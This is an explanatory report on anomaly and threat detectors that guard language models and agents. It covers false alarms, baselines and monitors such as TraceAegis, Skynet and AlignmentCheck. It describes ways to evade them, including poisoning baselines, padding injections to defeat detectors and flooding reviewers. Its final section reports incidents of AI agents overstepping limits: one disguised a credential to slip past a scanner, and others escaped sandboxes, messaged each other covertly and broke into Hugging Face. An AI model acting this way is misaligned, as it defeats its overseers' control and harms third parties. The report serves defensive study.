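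Building a new baseline takes little computing time. Chen and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder in less than 5 minutes, FreqMask-KM in about 10 minutes and LearnedMask-LoRA in about an hour, using one older graphics processor and activations they had already stored. Checking that the new examples are harmless takes more work. The old baseline also becomes useless for a detector of this kind when the language model changes, because every model has its own activations. The thresholds for the six models ranged from about 19 to 2,094.

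Threat detectors need maintenance as well. In *Escalate or Close*, Kisielewicz, Kędziora and Nguyen (2026) tested fast models that screen web requests and send suspicious ones to a slower check. One was Jev, a commercial model that gives a probability in answer to a fixed question, such as whether a request is an attack. When its maker released a new version, the probabilities for 19 of the 500 fixed test requests crossed 50 per cent. They conclude that an operator has to recalibrate after every such change.

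Updating the baseline can also add misuse to it. Axelsson listed this as a weakness of anomaly detection, since an attacker might train the system to treat illegitimate activity as normal. How easily this happens depends on how much of the baseline data the attacker supplies.

Suppose a detector tracks the average number of files an account downloads and raises an alarm when a download count exceeds that average by more than 3. At each update, the average moves a tenth of the way towards recent activity. If the attacker's account has its own average, the attacker can always download 3 files more than the current average without raising an alarm. The average then rises by 0.3 at each update, and after 100 updates it has risen by 30, ten times the margin the detector allows.

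A shared baseline is harder to move in this way. If the attacker supplies 1 per cent of the activity and everyone else's average stays the same, the shared average can rise by at most 3 × 0.01/0.99, or about 0.03 files. But a shared baseline fits each account less closely, so it is worse at detecting the takeover of a particular account. Sharing also doesn't protect a nearest-neighbour detector, which accepts an attack if the baseline contains a few similar ones, however many other users there are.

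When updating the baseline, the operator has to decide which flagged conversations to include. The detector will keep flagging harmless new uses if the operator leaves them all out, while including them all lets attackers shape the baseline. Having people review them avoids both problems, but it takes up the same reviewers' time that false alarms already do. An operator could keep an old, carefully checked baseline and investigate any slow drift away from it, although ordinary seasonal changes would cause drift too.

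### Who gets flagged

An average false positive rate can hide large differences between users. If the detector flags every message in a language that 1 per cent of users write in, and flags no one else, the average is 1 per cent, but those users cannot use the service.

Chen and colleagues found that a single threshold affected safe text unevenly, even when similar text was in the baseline. On LLaMA3 8B, they examined the 98 clusters with at least ten safe examples. The threshold that flagged 5 per cent overall flagged nothing in 71 of these clusters and more than half the examples in 7. People whose requests fall into one of those 7 clusters would have most of them flagged.

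Kisielewicz and colleagues found a similar pattern with Jev. Among 21 web hosts with at least 50 harmless test requests each, Jev flagged none of the requests to 11 hosts and 88 per cent of those to one other. That host's software kept sending a stray pair of curly brackets, and a user would have no way of knowing that these caused the false alarms.

Specialists are also likely to face more false alarms. Cunningham and colleagues found that their activation probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than their separate classifiers did. *BioFirewall* (2026) tested how models screen biological sequences and found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused to engage with 37.6 per cent of harmless sequences and Claude Opus 4.8 with 6.6 per cent. The models themselves refused, rather than a separate guard, but the results show how much a safeguard can burden one profession.

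False alarms from a threat detector probably fall mostly on people whose legitimate work resembles a listed harm, such as virologists, while those from an anomaly detector fall mostly on people who are rare in the baseline, including speakers of less common languages and anyone using a new feature. The evidence is indirect, because these studies compare kinds of text or requests instead of following users.

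### What an alarm sets off

Supporters of anomaly detection can reasonably reply that an alarm need not block anything, but each way of responding to an alarm tolerates a different error rate. The table compares error rates from Anthropic's classifiers with the calculated rate that human review would require.

| Response | Share of traffic | Cases per million | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse the request | 0.38% | 3,800 | First-generation classifiers |
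| Refuse the request | 0.05% | 500 | Final system of Cunningham and colleagues |
| Run a second classifier | 5.5% | 55,000 | First stage of the same system |
| Ask a person, with half the alarms real | 0.019% | 190 | Example with a base rate of 1 in 10,000 |

Cunningham and colleagues say that the first generation's refusal rate and computing requirements made it less practical to deploy. The tolerable refusal rate also depends on what the refusals prevent. In the example with a false positive rate of 1 per cent, the guard blocks about 105 harmless conversations for every harmful one. This could be worthwhile if the harmful one would have helped someone build a weapon, but not if it would have produced an offensive joke.

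**A second automated check** can handle many more false alarms. In the final system of Cunningham and colleagues, more than 99 per cent of the exchanges that reached the second stage were not refused. Suppose an anomaly detector sends its 95 true and 10,000 false alarms to another classifier, which confirms 95 per cent of the true ones and 1 per cent of the false ones. About 90 true and 100 false alarms remain, so precision rises from 1 to 47 per cent.

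This calculation assumes that the second check is as accurate on suspicious-looking cases as on ordinary ones. If the two checks tend to make the same mistakes, the second might confirm 10 per cent of the false alarms, and precision would be only 8 per cent. Different kinds of detector should therefore work better together than similar ones. Cunningham and colleagues found that the scores of their probe and a separate classifier were less correlated than those of two separate classifiers, and that combining the probe with a classifier stopped more jailbreaks.

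A second check can also undo the main advantage of anomaly detection, because if an alarm counts only when a guard model confirms it, the system catches only the new failures that the guard model recognises. *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026) calls this arrangement confirmation and distinguishes it from screening, where a second detector examines whatever the first one let through and either can raise the alarm. In one of its tests, screening raised recall from 88 to 92 per cent and the false positive rate from 2.6 to 4.3 per cent, and 58 per cent of requests needed the second check. An operator who wants to catch unlisted failures without all the extra false alarms needs a second check that can recognise harm it has no examples of, such as a capable language model asked a general question about safety.

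The second check also has to be cheap. Kisielewicz and colleagues point out that if a fraction b of traffic goes to a second check, that check costs more in total than the first when each use costs more than 1/b times as much. Jev costs about $26 per million requests, so the second check becomes the larger expense above $0.0005 per case if b is 5 per cent, or above $0.03 per case if b is 0.1 per cent. If a human review cost $1, reviewing 26 cases would cost as much as running Jev on a million requests.

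The number of reviewers limits human review, as does cost. If each alarm takes two minutes to review, 10,000 alarms a day require about 42 people working eight hours without a break. When alarms arrive faster than people can clear them, the backlog keeps growing. *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026) simulated this for data-sharing networks in which people approve flagged drafts. With the stricter of two classifiers and the lowest rate of drafting, three approvers could keep up with 200 participants but not with 500. A network of 5,000 would need 37 to 50 approvers, or 109 to 150 at a medium rate of drafting.

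Another automated stage can shorten the queue for human review. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026), which concerns a standard for connecting language models to tools, reports that such a stage cut the share of traffic needing human review from 68.5 to 38.6 per cent. The precision of automatic denials rose from 55 to 95 per cent, but the system also automatically denied 4.7 per cent of harmless traffic, up from 1.5 per cent.

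The high precision depended on the share of test traffic that was malicious, which the published counts imply was about 70 per cent. If only 0.01 per cent of traffic were malicious, and recall and the false positive rate stayed the same, fewer than 1 denial in 1,000 would be correct.

Reviewers make mistakes too. Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026), in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, showed real alarms to 12 employees of a security operations centre, a team that monitors an organisation's computers for attacks. The employees judged 83 per cent correctly but could rarely justify their decisions properly. If reviewers were right about 83 per cent of both true and false alarms, they would confirm about 79 of the 95 true alarms and 1,700 of the 10,000 false ones. This estimate is only a rough guide, because the study is small and the employees knew their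 own systems. Reviewers may make more mistakes when queues are long, since Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, describe "alarm burnout" among security analysts.

Waiting for more evidence can make weak alarms useful. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies because acting on every alarm is costly and ignoring alarms makes the detector useless. Suppose 1 account in 10,000 belongs to an attacker, and a conversation has a 95 per cent chance of raising an alarm if it is an attacker's and a 1 per cent chance if it is anyone else's. Each alarm from an account makes the odds that it belongs to an attacker 95 times higher. The probability is about 1 per cent after one alarm, 47 per cent after alarms in two conversations and 99 per cent after alarms in three.

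But this requires the false alarms to be independent, and anomaly detectors tend to raise them repeatedly for the same person. Someone who writes in an unfamiliar language may set off an alarm in every conversation for the same harmless reason, so the tenth alarm adds almost no evidence to the first. Waiting for more alarms also gives an attacker time, which matters if the first conversation can do serious damage.

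Attackers can exploit any response that uses up scarce attention. Axelsson cites old security advice that intruders should attack an alarm system during working hours, when staff are used to false alarms. Kisielewicz and colleagues tested a modern version of this tactic by adding about 3,000 meaningless characters to harmless web requests. Clef, a model similar to Jev from the internet company Cloudflare, flagged 97 per cent of them, and about ten such requests a second were enough to use up the slower check's capacity. An anomaly detector may be especially easy to flood, because an attacker can produce strange but harmless inputs without knowing anything about the threats the detector is meant to catch.

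## Whether the behaviour of AI agents is regular enough to model

False alarms are rarer when normal behaviour varies little, and an agent's tool calls vary much less than people's prompts do. An agent with 20 tools can arrange five calls in 3.2 million ways, far fewer than the forms that even a short message can take. Most of those arrangements would make no sense for the agent's job, so its normal runs may follow only a small number of patterns. Sendmail similarly used less than 1 per cent of the possible patterns of system calls in the experiment by Forrest and colleagues.

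Attackers also have trouble avoiding tool calls because, as Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) point out in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, a hijacked agent has to act through its tools. An injected instruction can use any wording, but the agent can't steal a file without reading it and sending it somewhere.

### A normal run and a hijacked one

*LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025), a paper on a set of open-source guards from Meta, gives an example. A user asks a travel-planning agent for a five-day beach trip under $2,000. An attacker has hidden text on a review site instructing the agent to summarise the user's chat history and send it to the attacker's server. The table adds three calls to the example.

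| Call | Normal run | Hijacked run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Opens a travel review site | Opens the same site and reads the hidden instruction |
| 2 | Sends a web request to a booking service for hotel prices | Sends a web request to the attacker's server, with the chat summary in the address |
| 3 | Sends a web request to a booking service for flight prices | Sends a web request to a booking service for flight prices |

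Both runs use the same tools in the same order, so a detector that records only tool names finds no difference. A detector that also records the arguments could detect that the agent has never contacted this server before. But a travel agent often contacts new sites, so a new server alone is weak evidence of an attack.

Zavrak (2026) argues in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* that most attacks on tool-using agents change the content of the calls but not their structure. Zavrak trained classifiers on labelled sessions and tested them on tasks absent from the training data. Classifiers that used only tool names, response lengths and a numerical code for the arguments reached an AUROC of 0.640. With embeddings of the arguments and responses, they reached 0.891.

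When the same tasks appeared in training and testing, the two figures were 0.898 and 0.992. The classifiers that did not see content had evidently learned mostly which tools went with which tasks. Even 0.891 may be too high, because the harmless sessions came from eight language models and the attacked sessions came from just one model, whose style a classifier could learn to recognise.

### Deriving rules from normal runs

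*TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) derives both the expected order of calls and the conditions on their content from recorded normal runs. In one example, an agent directs patients to hospital departments. Its first call fetches a list of symptom keywords, its second recommends departments, and each later call fetches a checklist from one department. For a patient with ankle pain and psychological distress, the agent may contact orthopaedics and psychiatry in either order.

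TraceAegis gives each tool a level, starting from the tool's earliest position in any normal run. Orthopaedics comes third in one run and psychiatry third in the other, so both get the third level and their order doesn't matter. TraceAegis then splits each run into units with one tool per level, here "keywords, recommendation, orthopaedics" and "keywords, recommendation, psychiatry". The agent has 18 departments, which form 306 ordered pairs but only 18 such units. A new combination of departments therefore raises no alarm if each department's unit has occurred before.

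A language model next writes the conditions for each unit. If knee pain and arm pain both led to orthopaedics in normal runs, both go into the rule for orthopaedics. TraceAegis checks that all the units in a new run match known units, then uses the language model to check whether the details meet the conditions. A run that contacts a department before fetching the keywords fails the first check. A run that sends a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department passes the first check but fails the second.

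Liu, Ruan and colleagues tested this on the hospital agent and on one that handles a company's purchase requests. For each agent they collected 1,300 normal runs and 300 abnormal ones. Half the abnormal runs had steps in an unfamiliar order, and half had a familiar order but the wrong content, such as psychiatry for back pain. The table compares two of the five language models they used. The false positive rates are calculated from the published precision, recall and accuracy, which imply 300 normal runs in each test.

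| Agent and language model | Unfamiliar order, caught | Wrong content, caught | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital, DeepSeek-V3 | 94% | 99% | 3% |
| Purchasing, DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 87% | 7% |
| Hospital, Gemma 3 27B | 95% | 91% | 36% |
| Purchasing, Gemma 3 27B | 100% | 43% | 22% |

Both models judge the order of calls well, but Gemma is much worse at judging content and raises many more false alarms. Without the split into units, DeepSeek's precision on the hospital agent fell from 97 to 65 per cent, because the rules mixed visits to several departments.

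In a second test, an internal team at a technology company attacked an agent that looks for security flaws in software. The agent normally collects context, prepares it, analyses the code, verifies the result by running the code and writes a report. One injection, hidden in a configuration file, made the agent write the report before verifying the result. TraceAegis caught 132 of 140 such altered sequences, but Liu, Ruan and colleagues give no false positive rate for this test.

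These agents are regular because their designers gave them fixed workflows. An operator who designed such a workflow could probably write down the permitted orders by hand, as with permission rules. Deriving the conditions on content automatically saves more work, because listing every symptom that belongs in orthopaedics would be tedious. Neither test shows how well the method works on an agent that plans its own steps for an unfamiliar task.

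### A baseline from more varied tasks

*Skynet* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents a one-class detector for less predictable agents. The detector represents each run as a graph whose points are the steps and whose links record their order, the flow of data and any delegation between agents. The baseline contains 4,494 normal runs of household tasks in a text simulation, simple science experiments and online shopping.

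During training, the researchers make harmless and rule-breaking variants of each normal run. A harmless variant might swap two independent steps. A rule-breaking variant might have an agent act outside its role, take data from an unexpected source, skip a hand-off or retry endlessly. The detector learns an embedding that puts harmless variants close to the original and rule-breaking ones further away. It then groups the normal runs into 150 clusters and scores a new run by its squared distance from the nearest cluster centre.

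Skynet isn't trained on real attacks, but the researchers chose the four kinds of rule-breaking because known attacks and failures involve them. The detector therefore has some knowledge of threats, though it doesn't depend on it heavily. Without the rule-breaking variants, recall fell from 94.8 to 90.7 per cent and the false positive rate rose from 0.7 to 1.1 per cent. Replacing the 150 clusters with a single centre lowered recall to 65.6 per cent, so normal agent behaviour evidently has many separate patterns.

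Zhang, Yu and colleagues compared Skynet with TraceAegis on three collections of abnormal runs and found false positive rates of 0.89 per cent for Skynet and 3.38 per cent for TraceAegis.

| Collection | Abnormal runs | Skynet recall | TraceAegis recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-SafetyBench | 111 from deliberate safety attacks | 100% | 96.4% |
| AgentErrorBench | 200 with mistakes but no attacker | 100% | 94.5% |
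| ATBench | 497 attacks and failures of many kinds | 82.7% | 34.6% |

In ATBench, Skynet caught 57 of 77 indirect prompt injections (74 per cent) and about the same share of failures that arose in the agent itself. Zhang, Yu and colleagues say these runs look the most like normal ones, and they recommend adding checks that read the content.

All the normal runs in this comparison came from one source and all the abnormal runs from others, so Skynet may partly be detecting the source. By Zavrak's count, ATBench also has 503 safe runs, which the test left out. ATBench uses 2,084 tools, few of which are likely to appear in the baseline's simulated households and shops. A detector that flagged every unfamiliar tool would catch most of ATBench's abnormal runs, but it would probably flag most of the safe ones too. AgentErrorBench is a fairer test, because two of its three task environments also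 appear in the baseline.

### Learning from constructed errors

*TrajAD*, by Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), learns from labelled examples of errors, which makes it a threat detector in design, although its title describes it as anomaly detection. To create the examples, the researchers altered one step in each correct agent run and had a language model continue from there. This produced failed tasks, needless detours and agents that carried on when a task was finished or impossible. These errors are procedural mistakes and involve no attacker.

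The resulting collection has 63,484 runs, half of them correct. The researchers trained a language model with 4 billion parameters on about nine-tenths of the collection and tested it on the rest. Training raised the model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is averaged here over normal and faulty runs, from 70.4 to 81.8 per cent. The model improved more at finding the step where the error began. It identified that step and quoted roughly the right content in 53.8 per cent of cases, compared with 5.5 per cent before training. An operator who knows where the error began can send the agent back to the last good step instead of restarting the whole task.

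Liu, Zhang and colleagues also trained TrajAD without one field, tasks in simulated physical environments. Its F1 score on that field was 83.1 per cent, almost the same as when the field was included in training, but it located errors less accurately. This is good evidence that knowledge of error types can carry over to new tasks. It doesn't show that TrajAD would recognise a new type of error, because the researchers created errors in the same ways in every field. A language model also wrote the text after each altered step, so TrajAD may have learned to recognise that model's writing.

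### Attacks in realistic proportions

Abbasi and colleagues audited eleven evaluations of detectors for agent traces, including those of TraceAegis, Skynet, TrajAD, LlamaFirewall and Zavrak's classifiers. In test sets that included both normal samples and attacks or anomalies, the attacks or anomalies made up between 16 and 86 per cent of the samples. No evaluation varied that share, and six did not test on a second benchmark or source. Only one tested against attackers who adapt to the detector.

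Abbasi and colleagues then ran their own experiments on AgentDrift, a set of 12,536 synthetic runs, of which 5,536 contain a hijack. They trained all their detectors with attack labels, so these are threat detectors. The simplest uses ten measures of behaviour, such as the number of calls, the share of tools with names like "send" or "delete", and the length of the tools' outputs. A combined detector adds a count of how often the agent called each tool. A sequence model uses the ten measures and also reads the calls in order.

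They set each threshold to catch 80 per cent of the attacks in the training data. The combined detector has an AUROC of 0.879, but if 20 of 1,000 sessions are attacks, it flags about 15 of them along with 188 harmless sessions. Its precision is 0.076, or about 12 false alarms for every true one. The sequence model does better, with an AUROC of 0.936 and a precision of 0.238, but about three in four of its alarms are still false.

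Precision depended almost as much on which harmless runs were in the test. About 27 per cent of them were "hard negatives", which are easy to mistake for attacks. At the same 2 per cent attack rate, the combined detector's precision would be 0.117 with only ordinary harmless runs and 0.039 with only hard negatives. Two companies with equally rare attacks could therefore get very different precision from the same detector.

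At this attack rate, TraceAegis with DeepSeek would have a precision of about 37 per cent on the hospital agent and 21 per cent on the purchasing agent. Skynet's recall on ATBench and false positive rate of 0.89 per cent would give a precision of about 65 per cent, which would make it a very useful alarm. However, that false positive rate comes from 5 alarms in 562 normal runs, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3 to 2 per cent, which would put the precision anywhere from about 85 down to 45 per cent. Precision would fall further if the agent were given harmless tasks unlike those in the baseline.

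### Unfamiliar tools

Operators keep giving agents new tools, so a detector has to handle calls to tools it has never encountered. To test this, Abbasi and colleagues hid the names of a growing share of AgentDrift's 103 tools and left the runs otherwise unchanged.

| Detector | AUROC, all tools familiar | AUROC, none familiar | False positive rate, all familiar | False positive rate, none familiar |
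|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour only | 0.830 | 0.830 | 28% | 28% |
| Behaviour and tool counts | 0.879 | 0.787 | 19% | 66% |
| Sequence model | 0.936 | 0.674 | 5% | 74% |
| Sequence model trained with some names hidden | 0.943 | 0.794 | 5–7% | 5–7% |

The ranking of the first three detectors reverses completely. The curves cross when about half the calls use familiar tools, so the better detector could lose its advantage well before a company replaces all its tools. If the company evaluated the detectors only on familiar tools, it would choose the one that later does worst.

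The reversal happens mainly because the detectors receive inputs that their training never covered. The sequence model represents every unfamiliar tool with the same list of numbers, but no training run contained an unfamiliar tool, so training never set those numbers to useful values. When the researchers held out a whole field of work with all its tools, this input raised the average log-odds of an attack by 6.5 for harmless runs, which multiplies the odds by about 680.

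Randomly hiding a fifth of the tool names during training mostly fixes this, because the model learns to score runs that contain unknown tools. Thresholds can still fail for other reasons. Another detector, which reads an embedding of each step, has no such untrained input and still ranked runs well in new fields. But its false positive rate rose from 0.1 to 10.6 per cent on web tasks, and its recall fell from about 80 to 35 per cent on banking tasks. An operator therefore has to check the threshold on local traffic even if the detector still ranks runs well.

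### A second benchmark

Abbasi and colleagues next applied the detectors trained on AgentDrift to recorded runs from AgentDojo, the benchmark that both Shi and colleagues and Costa and colleagues used to test permission rules. For comparison, they trained the same kinds of detector on AgentDojo and tested them on tasks left out of training.

| Detector | AUROC, trained on AgentDojo | AUROC, trained on AgentDrift |
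|---|---|---|
| Behaviour only | 0.741 | 0.482 |
| Behaviour and tool counts | 0.797 | 0.473 |
| Sequence model | 0.840 | 0.513 |
| Step embeddings | 0.956 | 0.481 |
| Words and phrases in the full text | 0.996 | 0.520 |

None of the detectors trained on AgentDrift did better than guessing. The combined detector flagged 22.4 per cent of harmless AgentDojo runs and 22.5 per cent of hijacked ones. The task is learnable, since the same designs succeed when trained on AgentDojo.

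Much of their success within each benchmark came from clues that have little to do with hijacking. In AgentDrift's training runs, the text "2026" appears in 74 per cent of ordinary harmless runs and under 5 per cent of attacked ones, because each category has its own template. In AgentDojo, searching for five fixed phrases from the attacks is enough to get an AUROC of 0.998. These clues don't transfer between benchmarks, and real attackers would have no reason to reproduce them.

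The detectors that ignore the text had a similar weakness. They relied heavily on the length of the tools' outputs, which tended to be short in attacked runs. An attacker who plants text in an output controls its length. Adding 1,200 characters to each injection cut the combined detector's recall from 77 to 3 per cent and the sequence model's from 68 per cent to zero. The researchers didn't check whether the longer injections would still hijack an agent.

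The experiment can't show which difference between the benchmarks caused the failure. Only 7.5 per cent of the tool calls in AgentDojo used tools that appeared in AgentDrift, and the benchmarks also differ in their tasks, kinds of attack and definition of a successful hijack. AgentDojo supplied only 392 harmless runs.

### What this means for one-class detectors

The results on rare attacks apply unchanged to one-class detectors, because precision depends only on the base rate, the recall and the false positive rate. These detectors may also flag a run only because it lacks the baseline's template, and this could have raised Skynet's recall in its test.

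Unfamiliar tools should cause problems for one-class detectors too, but Abbasi and colleagues didn't measure how much. Many would treat any new tool as anomalous in itself, so harmless runs that use it would get high anomaly scores from the first day. Hiding tool names during training would reduce these false alarms by teaching the detector that an unknown tool can be normal. But it would also make the detector less sensitive to an attacker who gets the agent to use a tool it has never needed before, which an anomaly detector should catch.

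The detectors' failure to transfer from AgentDrift to AgentDojo is less relevant to one-class detection. They had learned how hijacked runs differ from normal ones in AgentDrift, and that difference didn't hold in AgentDojo. A one-class detector learns only from normal runs, and its operator would normally collect those from the agents it will guard. A detector with a baseline from one company's agents would probably flag most of what another company's agents do, but this experiment didn't test that.

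### Judging each action against the request

The travel agent's web request in the example is suspicious mainly because the user asked for a beach holiday. If the user had asked the agent to send the chat history to that server, the same call would have been correct. AlignmentCheck, one of the guards in LlamaFirewall, uses a language model after each action to compare what the agent has done with the original request and decide whether the agent is now working towards something the user never asked for. Because the task defines what is normal, the operator needs no baseline of past traffic.

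This resembles writing new permission rules for each task, except that a language model judges each action directly. In the version Abbasi and colleagues tested, the model reads the names and arguments of tool calls but not the tools' outputs. An instruction hidden on a web page therefore reaches the model only if the agent copies the text into a tool call.

Chennabasappa and colleagues report that AlignmentCheck had recall above 80 per cent and a false positive rate below 4 per cent on Meta's own test of 300 harmless and 300 malicious scenarios. On recorded AgentDojo runs, it lowered the attack success rate from 17.6 to 2.9 per cent. It also lowered the share of tasks that agents completed from 47.7 to 43.1 per cent, which means it wrongly stopped about one in ten successful harmless runs.

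Abbasi and colleagues ran AlignmentCheck's published prompt on two other language models. With Llama 3.3 70B, it reached an AUROC of 0.930 on AgentDojo without training on either benchmark, while the detectors trained on AgentDrift reached only 0.47 to 0.52. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, it reached 0.934. These results suggest that whether an action serves the request is a more general sign of hijacking than tool counts or output lengths. However, Meta had already evaluated the prompt on AgentDojo and may have refined it with that benchmark in mind.

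Again, a good ranking did not produce a good alarm. With Llama, AlignmentCheck's own decision rule flagged 90 per cent of hijacked runs and 17.3 per cent of harmless ones. At a 2 per cent attack rate, its precision would be 0.096, or about nine false alarms for each true one. With Claude, the false positive rate was only 3.8 per cent and the precision 0.320. But on AgentDrift, Claude flagged 31.3 per cent of the harmless runs and its precision fell to 0.054, which an operator couldn't have predicted from the AgentDojo results.

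The method is also slow, because a large model has to judge every step. Skynet, by comparison, takes an average of 0.08 seconds to score a complete run. Meta's lighter guard, PromptGuard 2, checks the text the agent reads for known jailbreak wording. It lowered the attack success rate to 7.5 per cent by itself and left the share of completed tasks almost unchanged. Using both guards lowered the attack success rate to 1.8 per cent.

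For some legitimate tasks, such as carrying out the to-do list in Alice's email, a monitor can't determine from the user's request which actions belong to the task. A monitor that can't read the email may flag legitimate actions, while one that can read it may accept an injected item as part of the list. A monitor would also probably pass the coding agent that deleted the only copy of last month's results, because deleting files served the request to free some disk space.

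AlignmentCheck is not designed to catch a user who misuses the agent, since the agent's actions then match the request. A baseline of the agent's usual work can help catch such misuse. In some of the abnormal runs in the hospital test, users asked the agent to search for sensitive files. These runs belonged to the group of unfamiliar sequences, of which TraceAegis caught 94 per cent.

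## What deployed systems and incidents show

The experiments above used tasks and attacks that researchers had prepared. Companies publish much less about the guards they run on real agents, but some have described what their monitors look for. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems, and the intrusion left an unusually detailed record of what raised each alarm and how long it took.

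### What operators monitor

OpenAI monitors the coding agents its own staff use. According to the news site AINews, a language model called GPT-5.4 Thinking reads the full record of each session, including the agent's written reasoning. It checks whether the agent kept to what the user wanted and whether any action crossed the company's security or compliance boundaries, and it assigns a severity within 30 minutes of the session's end. AINews calls what the monitor detects a "potential anomaly", but by its account the monitor compares each session with the user's request and a description of what is forbidden, not with a baseline of earlier sessions. That makes it more like AlignmentCheck than Skynet.

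The trajectory monitor OpenAI built for a long-running research model also looks for threats, but OpenAI defines them very broadly, as any bypassing of a constraint or safety boundary. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes two of the incidents that led to the monitor. In one, a scanner blocked the model from using a login credential, so the model disguised the credential and carried on. In the other, the model was told to post its results only to Slack, but it escaped its sandbox, an environment meant to isolate it, and posted them on a public website. Other people had copied its method before OpenAI withdrew the post. OpenAI doesn't say when the incidents happened or what alerted its staff.

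The scanner was a signature detector, and it missed a form that its signature didn't cover. A monitor that reads the whole run has a better chance of catching this, because the model openly wrote that it was trying to get past the scanner.

OpenAI tested the new monitor by replaying a small set of tasks on which the model had misbehaved. It reports that the safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and that everything they missed was of low severity. One of the misses was a command that would have stopped every process the model had permission to stop on that machine. It did no damage only because it timed out, so the low rating seems to reflect the outcome more than the action. The test also used the kinds of failure that had prompted the new safeguards, so it is weak evidence of how well they catch new kinds.

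Anthropic's constitutional classifiers and Claude's assessments of its own conversations also look for harm. The clearest use of anomaly detection is at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a pipeline that detects anomalies in security records from the company's servers and uses a language model to separate real signals from routine noise. The pipeline protects servers from intruders, which is a conventional use of anomaly detection, and does not check what a chatbot or agent does for its users.

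*Input threats*, a guide from the security non-profit OWASP, recommends that operators look for both anomalies and threats. It advises them to define criteria for each risk, which can cover suspicious patterns, anomalies or signs of intent. For agents, it suggests an alert when a run departs from the expected sequence of tasks, or when two agents communicate for the first time. It also suggests planting bait, such as a decoy file. Bait requires no baseline or description of attacks, and it should cause few false alarms because no legitimate task needs it.

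OWASP warns that overly aggressive responses can disrupt legitimate use and advises operators to review their thresholds to limit alert fatigue. Its monitoring advice doesn't name a tolerable false alarm rate or explain how to collect a baseline, so operators still have to solve the problems that make anomaly detection difficult.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and ran the agents in sandboxes without direct internet access. The agents escaped the sandboxes, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems. An unreleased research model did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

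Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a summary in which the company says it believes the agents were trying to steal the test's solutions. ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident* reports that a review by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and about 700 joined the attack.

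The trouble had started two months earlier, in May, when agents in training began leaving messages for one another on an internal server that supplied them with software. They later used the server to reach the internet. The table lists the alarms in OpenAI's technical report together with the alarm at Hugging Face.

| Date in 2026 | What raised the alarm | Kind of evidence | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
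| Around 26 May | An OpenAI team saw agents exchanging messages and using the internet | Observation by staff; OpenAI doesn't say what prompted it | Agents kept finding ways to reach the internet |
| 27 June | A security tool detected a port sweep | Known pattern | Responders traced it to ExploitGym and let the test continue |
| 5 July | The software server had stopped working | Outage | OpenAI found the server compromised and rebuilt it |
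| By 13 July | Hugging Face's pipeline connected signals from its records | Unusual activity, sorted by a language model | Hugging Face cut off the agents' access |
| 19 July | A security tool detected unusual requests involving internal accounts | Unusual activity; OpenAI doesn't describe the baseline | OpenAI stopped the test |
| 20 July | Hugging Face recognised credentials that OpenAI had found | Information from the victim | The companies connected their investigations |

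### Alarms that did not stop the agents

OpenAI had three warnings before the agents reached Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. According to Engadget's *OpenAI details the failures that led to Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI disallowed the access its staff noticed in May, but the agents kept exploiting weaknesses through June.

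The alarm on 27 June was the best opportunity to prevent the intrusion. It was triggered by a port sweep, which checks many machines for services that respond. Security staff have long treated port sweeps as a sign that someone is preparing to break in. This one occurred within a day of the agents gaining administrator control of the server. The responders correctly traced it to ExploitGym and found that agents were using the server as a message board. The on-call staff then advised that the test did not need to stop. The agents first obtained confidential data from Hugging Face's systems two weeks later.

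Knowing what a port sweep usually means didn't help, because the agents had been assigned to find and exploit security flaws. The alarm looked like a side effect of the test, and nobody established whether the agents were attacking their assigned targets or OpenAI's own systems. An anomaly detector might have raised the same alarm and led to the same response. If a written rule had barred test agents from ever contacting machines outside their assigned environment, a violation would have been harder to dismiss.

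OpenAI took stronger action after the outage, but it investigated because the server had failed and only then found that agents had taken control of it. OpenAI removed shared credentials, closed the weaknesses it had found and resumed security tests on 7 July. The leaders responsible for the response still did not understand the significance of the agents' messages, although a team had seen them in May and responders saw them again in June. The agents reached the internet again on 8 July, about 47 hours after the rebuilt server came online.

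OpenAI's next reported alarm came eleven and a half days later, after the intrusion at Hugging Face had ended. OpenAI's staff did not connect the two events at first. As Willison (2026) highlights in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, they found out when they asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials that had turned up in OpenAI's investigation, and learned that Hugging Face had already done so because the attacker had used them. Three days earlier, OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach affected its own data.

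The main failure in June was the decision to let the test continue, which a detector that caught more cases would not have fixed. Better detection might have helped after 8 July, because OpenAI reports no alarm during the time the agents were inside Hugging Face's systems.

### How Hugging Face noticed

Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions* (2026) says that Hugging Face detected and contained the breach itself before OpenAI contacted it. This is some of the better evidence for anomaly detection in a working system, because the agents used flaws that Hugging Face did not know about and so could not have written signatures for in advance.

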